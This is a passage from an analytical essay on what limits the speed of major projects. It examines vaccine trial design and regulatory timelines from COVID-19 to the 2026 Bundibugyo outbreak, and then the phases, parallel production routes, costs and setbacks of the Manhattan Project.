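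Ebola vaccines had the same difficulty. Work on them began in the late 1970s, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, but outbreaks were too rare for easy testing. Even in the West African epidemic that began in 2014, cases came in scattered clusters, which hampered ordinary trials. Researchers in Guinea used ring vaccination, enrolling the contacts of a confirmed patient and the contacts of those contacts, because these people were more likely than most to fall ill soon. The trial established that the vaccine Ervebo protects against the Zaire species of the virus, according to allAfrica's *Two New Candidate Vaccines to Join Ebola Trial As Treatment Research Advances* (2026).

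Ring trials find cases faster, but they may need more of them if researchers randomize whole rings instead of individuals. One infectious person can cause several illnesses in the same ring, and those illnesses are not independent evidence. Based on the Guinea trial, Longini and colleagues estimate that such a trial would need about 600 cases to be as informative as an individually randomized trial with 150.

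Uganda launched a ring trial in early 2025 against Sudan virus, another relative of Ebola with no approved vaccine. The head of the World Health Organization (WHO) said it had started "with record speed" (MyJoyOnline). Preparations dated from a 2022 outbreak, and by 2025 Uganda had lead investigators and trained teams, according to NE Herald's *Ebola vaccination trial begins following recent outbreak*. The trial assigned each ring to vaccination either at once or 21 days later. The first ring had about 40 people, and Global Health NOW (2025) reported nine rings by 13 February. Nine rings of that size would contain about 360 people, fewer than the number of *cases* Longini and colleagues would want. The preparation had saved much institutional time, but a trial that small had little chance of measuring efficacy with any precision.

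The Democratic Republic of the Congo had the opposite problem in 2026, with thousands of infections before any vaccine efficacy trial had begun. Its government declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus, also a relative of Ebola, on 15 May. By 21 October the country had confirmed 9,552 cases, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026). The first participant in a ring trial called Tumaini received an injection on 23 October, according to Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026), 161 days after the declaration.

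Tumaini began with Ervebo, which already had a license for the Zaire species and a WHO stockpile, so a lack of doses explains little of the five-month delay. Much of that time was probably spent deciding whether Ervebo was worth testing against a different virus and preparing the trial. A vaccine designed for Bundibugyo virus took longer. The University of Oxford first gave its candidate to a volunteer on 24 July, according to IPPS's *Ebola (Bundibugyo) Day 75*. The candidate joined Tumaini on 30 November, when the country had more than 12,100 confirmed cases, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026).

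A shortage of infections did not hold the Tumaini trial back in its first weeks. In early November it had four rings. Yet by 7 November, according to Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026), the country had recorded nearly 11,000 cases, over 1,000 more than when the trial started. Each of those new patients could in principle have been the center of a ring. WHO expects results in early 2027.

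### Larger trials and better sites

Researchers can shorten the wait for infections, because they can change almost every term in the formula. The simplest change is to enroll more people. In the Marburg design, with a vaccine of 60% efficacy, a trial that enrolls 1,000 people a month reaches its final analysis after 16.7 months. At 10,000 a month it takes 5.9 months. Tripling enrollment to 30,000 a month shortens the trial by less than two more months, to 4.2.

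Recruiting that fast requires clinics, laboratories and staff who are ready to start. Each Warp Speed trial had between 86 and 130 sites, and NIH supplied many of them by combining networks it already funded, several of which were for HIV research. White volunteers signed up faster than others, and some sites paused enrollment so that the trials would include more people from the groups at greatest risk.

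At the attack rate in the example, a trial with 300,000 participants instead of 30,000 would have cut the wait for 150 cases from 4.3 months to about 13 days. But Moderna's two doses and the build-up of immunity would still have taken six weeks, and 150,000 people would have had to receive a vaccine of unknown value. The FDA also wanted about two months of safety follow-up after the last dose, so beyond a certain size extra participants would not have brought authorization forward.

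Researchers can also put trial sites where the virus is spreading fastest. But they must choose the sites months in advance, and lockdowns or changes in behavior can reduce infections by the time participants have had both doses. The five Warp Speed trials spread this risk over 16 countries.

Recruiting the contacts of known patients is a more precise way to find people at high risk. Johnson, Jackson and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Efficiency Gains of Innovative Designs of Two-Arm Vaccine Trials for COVID-19*, simulated vaccine trials for a disease like COVID-19. A trial of contacts needed about 1,900 participants, while one that recruited at random needed about 11,300. At 32 people a day, the average enrollment in the simulation, recruitment would take about two months for the trial of contacts and almost a year for the other.

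These trials were small partly because they aimed to show only that the vaccine had some effect, which took 24 cases, rather than that its efficacy exceeded 30%. The method also requires contact tracers who can find and enroll a patient's contacts within about ten days, and a single-dose vaccine that works within about two weeks. Johnson and colleagues did not expect the method to suit a two-dose COVID-19 vaccine, because most contacts who caught the virus would do so before their second dose.

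### Early stopping and deliberate infection

Part of a trial's length depends only on its statistical plan. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) simulated several plans for a two-dose vaccine with 50% efficacy, counting the days from the start of the trial to a full license. A trial that watched all 30,000 participants for 180 days took 476 days. Choosing the best observation period for the expected course of the epidemic reduced this to between 326 and 380 days. Allowing the trial to stop early, with an analysis every 30 days, reduced it to between 246 and 306, at least 170 days less than the 180-day plan, without adding participants. Early stopping depends on a reasonably active epidemic and on sites that can run a more complicated trial.

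Berry and colleagues also simulated a human challenge trial, in which researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them. The simulated trial had 250 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 25, and four fifths of them received the vaccine. The team assumed that exposure would infect 90% of the rest, so 14 days of observation would be enough. Their assumptions add up as follows.

| Step | Fixed 180-day trial | Challenge trial |
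|---|---|---|
| Preparing the virus and finding a suitable dose of it | None | 30–120 days |
| Enrollment | 120 days | 1 day |
| Two doses and the immune response | 56 days | 56 days |
| Watching for infections | 180 days | 14 days |
| Application and FDA review | 120 days | 120 days |
| Total | 476 days | 221–311 days |

A challenge trial, which deliberately infects volunteers, removes more than 90% of the wait for infections but cuts the total time by only a third to a half. The gain is smaller when the alternative is an ordinary trial that can stop early. Against that alternative, a challenge trial finishes about a month sooner if preparation takes 30 days. If preparation takes 90 days, it finishes about a month later, unless the virus is spreading slowly. Some scientists thought preparation would take one or two years, in which case an ordinary trial with early stopping would almost always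 finish sooner.

Moderna's actual trial took 144 days from the first injection to authorization, less than any of these simulations. It was faster because the vaccine was far more than 50% effective, infections surged, and the final decision came 33 days after the efficacy result instead of the simulated 120. With a 33-day decision, the challenge trial could have taken as little as 134 days. But Berry and colleagues doubted that the FDA would accept a vaccine tested on only 200 people, so they added a 106-day safety study of 5,000 people. In their simulation, this study ran alongside the 120-day application and review and added no time. With a 33-day decision, it would have delayed authorization and made the challenge trial slower than Moderna's.

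A challenge trial could have helped more by starting earlier, since 250 volunteers need very few doses. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in *My vaccine crackpottery* that a well-run civilization would have approved the first vaccines by about March or April 2020, using challenge trials and trillions of dollars for manufacturing. That date looks too early. Even with the virus ready and no earlier safety trial, a challenge trial that began with Moderna's first injection on 16 March would have lasted until 11 May, to allow for two doses, 14 days for immunity to build and 14 days of observation. A test of a single dose might have ended in mid-April, but nobody would have known which dose to use.

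Approval in the summer of 2020 is easier to defend, though regulators would have had to accept much less safety data. Few doses would have been available unless the factories had also started much sooner. More than 32,000 people had registered as willing to join a challenge trial by late July, so volunteers were not the constraint. Opponents held that even one death in a healthy volunteer would be unconscionable. Aaronson replied that the deaths of people waiting for a vaccine should count equally, and on that view a challenge trial is easy to justify if it saves time.

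### Antibodies as a substitute for cases

Researchers can avoid counting illnesses if they know an immune marker, such as an antibody level, that reliably predicts protection. They can vaccinate a few hundred people, measure the marker in their blood and have an answer within weeks, even without an epidemic. In 2020 nobody knew what antibody level protected against COVID-19, and the FDA asked for direct evidence of efficacy.

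The event-driven trials helped fill that gap. Because the Warp Speed trials shared definitions and laboratory tests, researchers could look across several vaccines for immune responses that correlated with protection. Berry and colleagues point out that a challenge trial could do the same, since researchers would know exactly when each volunteer was exposed to the virus. Either way, researchers have to observe infections first, so the time is saved on later vaccines.

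A marker is also less reliable for a different virus. Four studies found that Ervebo produced low levels of antibodies that bind to Bundibugyo virus, Clinical Trials Arena reports. WHO's advisers could not tell from these results whether the vaccine would prevent the disease. They thought it might prevent deaths without preventing many illnesses, so they recommended a field trial. For Sudan virus, a registry entry on Veeva describes a study that will measure safety and antibodies in 250 healthy adults. It can go ahead without an outbreak but cannot show how many illnesses those antibodies would prevent.

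## Emergency authorization, rolling review and overlapping trial phases

Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech had both reported high efficacy by 16 November 2020, and both had US authorization by 18 December. The FDA normally takes about a year to review a new vaccine, and companies spend further time between the earlier steps. Part of the time saved in 2020 would otherwise have been spent waiting, but the rest would have produced more evidence.

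### Waiting in the ordinary sequence

A vaccine developer runs animal studies and then applies to the FDA for permission to test the vaccine in people. Phase I checks safety in a small group, Phase II compares doses and immune responses in a larger one, and Phase III measures efficacy in thousands of people. According to the review *Fast Tracking*, the phases usually follow one another but may overlap. After the trials, the developer applies for a license, and the FDA reviews the application.

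*Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that medicines for infectious diseases spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development, based on ten years of European registration data. Development times ranged from eight months for the Pfizer-BioNTech and Janssen COVID-19 vaccines to more than 18 years for the antibiotic oritavancin. An earlier applicant had withdrawn oritavancin, and its manufacturing process needed several adjustments.

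Two of the waits in this sequence have published averages. The gap between Phase II and Phase III averaged 17 months in the Tufts study. The FDA took a median of 12 months to review the 21 new vaccines it approved between 2010 and 2020, according to *Comparison of COVID-19 Vaccine Approvals at the US Food and Drug Administration*. Together these waits total 29 months, or about a third of 7.3 years. The share is rough because the three figures cover different products and people do useful work during both waits.

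Getting a trial started can also be slow. In the United States, more than a year can pass between a company's first meeting with the FDA and its first enrolled patient, while it takes only months in some other countries, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Clinical Trials Arena's *US launches Operation Trailblazer to strengthen clinical trials* reports that Phase I trials take seven months on average in China and 17 or more in the United States. Most of that difference probably comes from permissions, contracts and recruitment, or from differences in what the trials test, because human biology can hardly account for ten months or more.

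### Overlapping phases and animal studies

Researchers can combine two phases in one trial under a single protocol, the document that sets out who may take part, what participants receive and how the team will analyze the results. At a planned point, the researchers look at the early data, choose a dose and continue recruiting at the same sites. This avoids a second round of applications, contracts and site preparation.

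The Tumaini trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo combines Phases II and III, and new vaccines can join it after it has started. CEPI reports that when Oxford's vaccine against Bundibugyo virus was ready for efficacy testing, it needed the national regulator's approval but not a trial of its own.

Developers can also run some animal studies at the same time as human trials, as at least half of the Warp Speed companies did. Early safety tests in animals still have to come first unless the developer has equivalent data from a similar product, but studies of whether vaccinated animals resist infection can continue while the first volunteers receive their doses. Unlike building a factory at risk, which can lose only money, this overlap could expose volunteers to harm because a bad result might arrive after they have received the vaccine. Small early trials limit the number of people exposed,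 and earlier use of the same technology in people makes a surprise less likely.

### Reviewing data as they arrive

In a rolling review, a company submits each part of its evidence when it is ready, and the regulator starts reading before the final trial ends. Canada's regulator created such a process for COVID-19 vaccines, and the FDA made a similar arrangement for emergency requests. In *Emergency Use Authorization for Vaccines to Prevent COVID-19* (2021), which updated its October 2020 guidance, the FDA told companies to send detailed manufacturing data at least a month before applying. It also asked to be told within 24 hours about any early analysis that might lead to an application.

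The median review of a COVID-19 vaccine in the United States took 21 days, compared with the usual 12 months. The comparison overstates how much faster the FDA worked, because the 21 days exclude the reading it did before each application. Rolling review takes that work off the critical path but does not reduce it. By contrast, the US government licensed a polio vaccine in 1955 without such preparation, on the day its trial results became public.

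Britain authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine shortly before the United States did on 11 December, and the European Union followed later that month. The United States did not grant full approval until the next year.

### The legal standard for emergency use

During a declared emergency, US law allows the FDA to authorize an unapproved product for a serious or life-threatening disease if there is no adequate, approved and available alternative, the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks, and it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective". For full approval, the company has to show that the product *is* safe and effective.

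The FDA wanted more than this minimum because millions of healthy people would receive the vaccines. It expected at least one well-designed Phase III trial that showed safety and efficacy "in a clear and compelling manner". It therefore made its main concessions on the length of follow-up and the time for review.

| | Full approval of a vaccine | COVID-19 vaccine EUA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal test of efficacy | Effective | Reasonable to believe it may be effective |
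| Efficacy evidence the FDA wanted | Completed trials, often with years of follow-up | At least one Phase III trial, possibly at an early analysis |
| Safety follow-up | Generally at least six months | Median of two months after the last dose |
| Median review time | 12 months | 21 days |

### The two-month rule

On 6 October 2020 the FDA published its requirement for a median of two months' follow-up, meaning that at least half of the vaccinated participants had to be two months past their final dose before a company could expect authorization.

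Two FDA vaccine officials, Krause and Gruber (2020), gave the reasons for two months of follow-up in *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*. Harmful reactions plausibly linked to a vaccine generally begin within six weeks, so two months would give most of them time to appear and doctors time to evaluate them. Some of the earliest antibodies peak within two to four weeks of vaccination. If a trial stopped then, researchers might mistake brief protection for something more lasting, whereas a serious decline in protection might start to show in the second month.

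Peter Marks, who headed the FDA center that regulates vaccines, named the conditions he had in mind, including Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. The agency also normally wanted safety data on at least 3,000 people, as Mezher (2020) reported in *Marks sheds more light on COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance*. If a reaction affects one person in 1,000, a group of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. In a trial of 30,000 people, half of them vaccinated, the two-month rule covers at least 7,500 vaccinated people, which gives the same chance of including a reaction that affects one person in 2,500. A single case would not prove that the vaccine was responsible, and much rarer reactions could easily be absent from the trial. Waiting six months instead of two would have revealed more delayed reactions but done little to reveal very rare ones. Marks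 relied on monitoring after the vaccine was in use to detect those.

The White House objected to the guidance, and PharmTech (2020) attributed a delay of several weeks in publishing it to that opposition. Two anonymous officials denied that anyone had blocked it and said it had gone through the normal review (GBH, *FDA releases long-awaited COVID-19 vaccine guidance*, 2020). The FDA disclosed part of its advice in briefing papers for its outside advisers hours before it issued the full document (RAPS, *FDA issues COVID-19 vaccine EUA guidance after clash with White House*, 2020).

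The dispute was partly about the presidential election on 3 November. The first volunteer in Moderna's final trial received an injection on 27 July and was due a second on 24 August, so even that person would not reach two months after the last dose until 24 October. Half of the vaccinated participants could not reach that point until some weeks later. Other critics thought two months was too short, and draft WHO guidelines called for three. Krause and Gruber acknowledged arguments for a longer wait, because some of the vaccines used technologies that had never produced a licensed vaccine.

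The rule probably delayed authorization by no more than two or three weeks. Moderna's authorization came 33 days after its efficacy result. If the FDA's review took about the median 21 days, that left 12 days to complete the follow-up and prepare the application. Pfizer's delay might have been slightly longer. The company had forecast results for late October, according to Roll Call, and a 21-day review of an application made then would have ended around 20 November, three weeks before the actual date. Both estimates assume that the manufacturing data would have been ready in time. If those data were late, as they may have been, the rule caused less delay.

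Health workers gave about three million doses in the first weeks of the campaign. If vaccination had begun three weeks earlier at the same pace, about three million people would have received a first dose three weeks sooner, during a severe winter surge. The wait therefore did real harm, though much less than delaying the whole campaign by three weeks would have, because factories had not yet made enough doses. It also gave the FDA a better chance of catching a common serious reaction before tens of millions of people received the vaccine. Former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb thought companies would follow the guidance because they needed the public to see the agency's endorsement.

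### What regulators gave up

The FDA had unusually good evidence on common side effects in 2020 because the trials were so large. Its evidence was weaker on anything that took time to appear. It authorized the vaccines without the usual six months of safety data and could not know how long protection would last. By comparison, median follow-up in two trials of the shingles vaccine Shingrix was 3.1 and 3.9 years.

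Researchers could collect some of this evidence after authorization, but only by keeping a placebo group. Its volunteers have good reason to want a vaccine once one is available, and researchers lose their comparison after the volunteers receive it. Early authorization can therefore delay some evidence and make other evidence impossible to collect. For this reason, Krause and Gruber argued that an EUA should not by itself require companies to tell volunteers which injection they had received. The FDA expected companies to continue collecting placebo-controlled data "for as long as feasible".

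### The RECOVERY trial

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested treatments for hospital patients with COVID-19, started quickly because its design was simple. The University of Oxford ran it through ordinary National Health Service hospitals. Staff entered a few details about each consenting patient on a website, which randomly assigned the patient to usual care alone or usual care plus one of several drugs. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days, so the trial needed few extra tests or visits. Researchers could add or drop a drug without setting up a new trial.

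Before Moderna and Pfizer-BioNTech began their final trials, RECOVERY had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Dexamethasone was easier to test quickly than a vaccine because RECOVERY's participants were already ill, so researchers did not have to wait for infections, and many outcomes came within weeks. It was also an old drug with known side effects and existing factories. But a vaccine trial can still test several products under one protocol, as RECOVERY did, and Tumaini has done so.

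### The 100 Days Mission

In June 2021, the G7 backed the 100 Days Mission, which aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of recognizing a pandemic threat. For vaccines, this is less than a third of the time Pfizer-BioNTech took. A two-dose vaccine on Moderna's schedule needs 28 days between doses, and the FDA's 2020 rule would add two months of follow-up. That leaves less than two weeks for design, manufacture, early trials and review. The goal therefore depends on single-dose vaccines, on using immune markers instead of counting illnesses, or on regulators who accept a shorter follow-up because they already know the technology well.

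The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat judged the 100-day target "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* of January 2026. Several major donors had cut research budgets, and the US government had closed programs for new COVID-19 vaccines and for antiviral drugs. The secretariat's own mandate ends in March 2027.

The Bundibugyo outbreak tested the preparations a few months later. CEPI, an international organization that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, activated six networks of laboratories, manufacturers and other specialists within three days of the international emergency declaration and issued its first vaccine contracts within two weeks. The Serum Institute of India made enough of the active ingredient for Oxford's first trials in 14 days. Two CEPI staff members, Lurie and Kelland (2026), wrote in *100 days into the Bundibugyo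 emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough* that the first volunteers received experimental vaccines 80 days after the first reported case, less than half the time this took in the West African Ebola epidemic. Moderna reached the same stage in 66 days in 2020, counted from the genetic sequence rather than the first reported case.

Moving from the first volunteer to efficacy testing took longer, 129 days for Oxford's vaccine. In 2020, Moderna's had taken about as long and Pfizer-BioNTech's a month less. At day 100 of the emergency there was no approved vaccine, and CEPI still needed $128 million to keep the program on schedule. Preparation had sped up the start of development, but not the decisions, funding and field work needed for a large trial.

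### AI and trial documents

Writing the protocol is one part of trial preparation that AI might shorten. In late 2025 CEPI and PATH, a nonprofit global health organization, began assessing commercial AI tools for the task (Wairimu, 2026, *Accelerating outbreak clinical trials*). Ten companies submitted proposals, and a committee of specialists scored them on technical performance, regulatory compliance, document quality, ease of use and readiness. Shortlisted companies then received the same outbreak scenario and had to produce a protocol, a consent form and one other document.

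Several tools made early drafting faster, but some drafts had gaps that took experts substantial work to fill. CEPI and PATH have not yet measured how much time the tools save overall and are planning a pilot to do so. The gain will depend on what else is holding up the trial, since a draft finished in an hour still has to go through weeks or months of ethics review. A team can also save drafting time by preparing a protocol before an outbreak and adapting it, as CEPI's networks did in 2026.

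### The US programs of September 2026

On 30 September 2026 the US health department announced SURPASS, a five-year program to redesign clinical trials. The department's research agency, ARPA-H, will fund teams that include a drug developer (Owens, 2026, *HHS launches project to speed up clinical trials*). The teams will work on running trials without separate phases, analyzing data during a trial, and automating routine work. Three related projects will prepare more hospitals to run trials, build shared data systems, and help patients with complex cancers use their own medical data. The department is also considering ending the traditional phases more generally (Jensen, 2026, *HHS kicks off new programs to speed clinical trials*).

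The program's manager, Daria Fedyukina, saw no reason it could not cut development times by half or more. Removing both the 17-month gap before Phase III and the 12-month review would shorten a 7.3-year development timeline by only a third. To halve it, teams would also have to remove other waits or shorten the trials.

SURPASS teams may do this partly by enrolling fewer patients and using computer models to predict outcomes. Doctors for America, a physicians' group, objected in *ARPA-H's SURPASS Program* (2026) that such trials could miss rare or delayed harms, and that the government had not explained how it would validate the models. If a trial treats half as many patients, a reaction must be twice as common for the trial to have the same chance of including a case. If simulated patients replace the control group, doctors would still observe everyone who received the drug, but they would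 depend on the model to predict which illnesses would have happened anyway.

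## The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project spent most of its time deciding whether to attempt a bomb and then building factories to make the explosive material. It did not have to wait for trial volunteers or satisfy a regulator. Scientists were still working out how to make the bombs while the factories were being built, and twice in 1944 a discovery threatened to make a large part of the investment useless.

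### Three phases of commitment

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nuclei, a process called fission that releases a great deal of energy. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) divides the six and a half years from that discovery to the bomb into three phases.

| US government commitment | Dates | Length | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
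| None | January–October 1939 | 9 months | None |
| Minor | October 1939–September 1942 | 35 months | $15 million |
| Major | September 1942–August 1945 | 35 months | $1.8 billion |

The minor phase began when President Roosevelt, after a warning from Albert Einstein, set up a committee on uranium under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. Its first grant was $6,000, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history (Gosling, 2010). The major phase began when the army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had been running its domestic construction, in charge of the whole effort. The two phases were equally long, but the government spent about 120 times as much in the major one.

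The years of small budgets produced some useful research. By 1941 university laboratories had established which form of uranium would sustain a chain reaction, in which each fission triggers more, and had discovered plutonium, a second possible explosive. A program fully funded in 1939 would still have had to wait for some of this research, though more money could have sped up other parts of it. In November 1939 the committee recommended buying 50 tons of uranium oxide at once. The first reactor to sustain a chain reaction contained that amount, along with 400 tons of graphite. Shortages of both materials delayed its construction, and it did not run until December 1942.

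### The neglected British report

In a May 1941 review, the National Academy of Sciences told the government not to expect a bomb before 1945, and a second review in July promised no immediate applications. But also in July, the British MAUD Committee reported that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in about two years.

The British sent the report to Washington and heard nothing for several weeks. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British program, flew over to find out why. According to the Nuclear Museum, Briggs had put the report in his safe without showing it to his committee. Oliphant took the news to the Berkeley physicist Ernest Lawrence, and it eventually reached Vannevar Bush, who headed the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the agency that contracted out most civilian war research.

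Ord says Briggs kept the report from American scientists for five months. Gosling's history suggests less time was lost, because Bush and his colleague James Conant had received a draft in July through their own London office. Within three months, on 9 October, Bush described the British findings to Roosevelt, who told him to move as fast as possible on research but not to start production. Scientists who could have used the report still went without it for part of those three months.

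Approvals and administrative decisions took more time after October. Bush sent Roosevelt a confirming American study on 27 November, and Roosevelt approved it in a short handwritten note 53 days later, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Bush had already appointed program chiefs by then, and by spring 1942 the project had "plenty of money, but too little time". The army took over construction in the summer, but its first commander put off buying a site in Tennessee to study the matter further. Groves secured the site within two days of his appointment in September.

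These delays probably set the project back some months, though by less than their combined length. Laboratory work continued throughout, and some of the results that guided the choice of factories came only in 1942.

### Several routes at once

A bomb needed either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, which has to be made in a reactor. In 1942 there were several possible ways to separate uranium and none had worked on an industrial scale. Nobody knew how much material a bomb would take, either. Scientists in Chicago told Groves their estimate was right to within a factor of ten, and he compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

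Conant thought that the methods of producing material for a bomb looked equally promising, but that one might be ready six months or a year before another. Dropping some of them early could therefore mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". In May 1942 the OSRD's uranium committee recommended pursuing three ways of enriching uranium (increasing its share of uranium-235) as well as the plutonium route. In November the project's leaders dropped the centrifuge, one of the enrichment methods, from their production plans. They went straight to full-scale plants for the other three methods, skipping the usual pilot plants, although the plutonium route did get a smaller trial reactor.

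On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium plant. The first chain reaction took place the next day.

| Plant | Construction began | Still missing at that point | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic enrichment, Oak Ridge, Tennessee | February 1943 | A final design | First four units ran together in April 1944, four months late |
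| Gaseous diffusion enrichment, Oak Ridge | June 1943 | A workable barrier, the key component | Production from January 1945 |
| Plutonium reactor, Hanford, Washington | Between June and October 1943 | Experience with the trial reactor | Start-up in September 1944, then a stall |

ASCE's *Hanford B Reactor* gives June 1943 as the start of construction at Hanford, while the Hanford Site's *B Reactor* gives October. Either way, work began before the trial reactor at Oak Ridge first ran on 4 November.

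The electromagnetic plant suffered most visibly from the lack of a pilot plant. In its first months, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out, until Groves shut down the first unit in December 1943 and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. A pilot plant would have exposed many of these faults more cheaply, but building and running one first would probably have taken longer than the four months the project lost.

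Crews at the gaseous diffusion plant put up buildings covering two million square feet while chemists were still looking for a barrier that worked. Norris (2008), in *Lessons of the Manhattan Project*, describes a factory where workers had almost finished installing machines to make one type of barrier when Groves decided that another would be better. The workers then replaced the new machines with different ones.

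By mid-1944 neither enrichment plant was producing what the project needed. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, then drew Groves's attention to thermal diffusion, a fourth enrichment method that the navy had been developing on its own. The project's leaders had passed over it more than once because it could not produce bomb-grade uranium by itself. Oppenheimer pointed out that it could supply slightly enriched uranium to the other plants for further enrichment. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running, using steam from the power station already built for gaseous diffusion. The plant was producing by early 1945 and accounted for about 1% of the project's cost.

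By spring 1945 the uranium was passing through all three plants in turn. Lenfle (2011), in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, argues that earlier writers on parallel approaches, including Nelson, missed this possibility. They treated the approaches as competitors from which a manager eventually picks a winner. At Oak Ridge no single method was good enough, and three such plants would have counted as three failures under Scherer's calculation for parallel approaches. Managers got their uranium by combining methods, including one they had previously rejected. This worked because every plant made the same material at a different level of enrichment, so the output of one could feed the next.

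### Costs and staffing

Ord gives the following breakdown of the project's costs, based on figures up to the end of 1945.

| Expense | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | 26% |
| Electromagnetic plant | 24% |
| Rest of Oak Ridge | 10% |
| Hanford | 20% |
| Los Alamos | 4% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Special materials, heavy water, aircraft and administration | 12% |

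Los Alamos and the other research cost roughly $150 million, about 8% of the total. About two thirds of all the money went on construction and one third on running the finished facilities. Construction's share was as high as 89% for the gaseous diffusion plant.

Construction also accounted for two thirds of the project's roughly 220,000 person-years of labor. The workforce peaked at a little over 125,000 in June 1944, but conditions were poor and many workers soon left, so around 500,000 people worked on the project at some point. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimates that it employed 6,000 to 10,000 scientists, or 1 to 2% of that total.

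The Manhattan Project was affordable for a country at war. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4% of national income, and the whole program cost as much as nine days of the war. Its priority also gave it access to resources that money could not quickly buy. Copper was too scarce for the electromagnetic plant's magnets, so the army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the US Treasury to use instead.

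The first bomb to explode, in a test on 16 July 1945, used plutonium, so the uranium plants may not have made it ready any sooner. The uranium route also cost about three times as much as the plutonium route. But a year before the test, the plutonium bomb had seemed unlikely to work.

### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos was working on two bomb designs. It expected the simpler one to work with either uranium or plutonium and gave it most of the staff. A small group worked on a harder design, known as implosion, as a backup.

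The laboratory's early plutonium samples were tiny and came from a particle accelerator in Berkeley. In spring 1944 the laboratory received the first samples from the Oak Ridge trial reactor, and measurements showed that reactor-made plutonium was unsuitable for the simpler design. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned that a problem like this might arise, but measuring its severity required plutonium from a working reactor, and the Oak Ridge reactor had taken about nine months to build. Better theory could perhaps have made the laboratory take the warning more seriously, but it could not easily have replaced the measurement.

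On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the simpler plutonium bomb. Hanford's first reactor was almost complete, but there was no workable bomb design that could use its plutonium. DuPont could have avoided this risk by waiting for the measurements that led to the decision before it started building, but plutonium production would then have started about a year later. The early construction would now be useful only if Los Alamos could make implosion work.

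Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within about two weeks, moving most of its people to implosion and setting up new divisions for the explosives and for the bomb as a whole. Conant transferred scientists from Chicago and Oak Ridge and hired all the machinists he could find, and the army supplied technically trained soldiers. In a letter to Groves the day after the decision, Oppenheimer wrote that the measurements might still be misleading. He proposed winding down the old program so that, for the next month, the laboratory could return to it without losing more than a month's work.

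The laboratory could reorganize quickly because the backup group already existed and had made some progress, helped by suggestions from the mathematician John von Neumann in late 1943. The laboratory settled the design around the end of February 1945 and tested the bomb on 16 July, 364 days after abandoning the simpler bomb.

### The Hanford stall

Just after midnight on 27 September 1944, Hanford's first reactor reached a higher power than any earlier reactor. About three hours later the power started to fall, and by the evening of 28 September the reactor had stopped. The next morning it restarted, reached the same power, and then declined again.

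The physicist John Wheeler told Web of Stories that he worked out the cause from the timing, which suggested that one product of the reaction was decaying into another that absorbed the neutrons the reactor needed. He searched a wall chart of atomic nuclei for a pair with the right lifetimes and found iodine and xenon. Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* explains that nobody could have observed the effect at the lower power of earlier reactors. So the trial reactor at Oak Ridge had given no warning.

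The remedy was more uranium, and the reactor had room for it because the DuPont engineer George Graves had insisted on a margin for error. The design had called for 1,500 fuel channels, and the company increased the number to 2,004. In an account published by the Nuclear Museum, a colleague recalls that the change came when the shield blocks were just ready to ship and that "the lost time was acceptable". Some scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious. The reactor ran steadily with about 1,950 channels in use, so it needed nearly all of the extra ones.

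The first irradiated uranium came out of the reactor on 25 December, and Los Alamos received its first Hanford plutonium on 2 February 1945. The stall delayed production by less than three months, since the uranium had to spend time in the reactor anyway. Without the spare channels, DuPont might have had to rebuild a reactor that had taken about a year to build and whose inner parts were now too radioactive to reach.

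DuPont had given lower priority to parts of the site that could wait. In summer 1943, short of workers and final blueprints, it stopped work on the plants that would extract plutonium from the irradiated uranium so that its crews could concentrate on the reactor. It finished the first two extraction buildings by December 1944, the month in which the first uranium was ready to leave the reactor. The extraction plants had spare time in their schedule, which Kelley and Walker would later call float, and the pause seems not to have delayed the project.

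### Insight and grind

Ord sorts the steps towards the bomb by whether they needed insight or grind. Insight is sudden progress by very talented people, such as a theoretical breakthrough. Grind is steady progress that a program can get by spending money or adding less skilled labor. Most tasks fall between the two.

The uranium bomb was fairly easy to design, but separating enough uranium for it took the project's largest factories. Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945, but the bomb was not ready until the summer because production was the limit. Faster design work at Los Alamos would have made little difference.

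The plutonium bomb needed more insight. Making the plutonium was comparatively cheap, but Ord doubts that implosion would have been ready in time without von Neumann, Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky. Even so, design and production finished close together. Plutonium began to arrive in quantity in May 1945, and the test followed in July. A faster design could hardly have brought the test forward by more than about two months unless Hanford had also delivered sooner.

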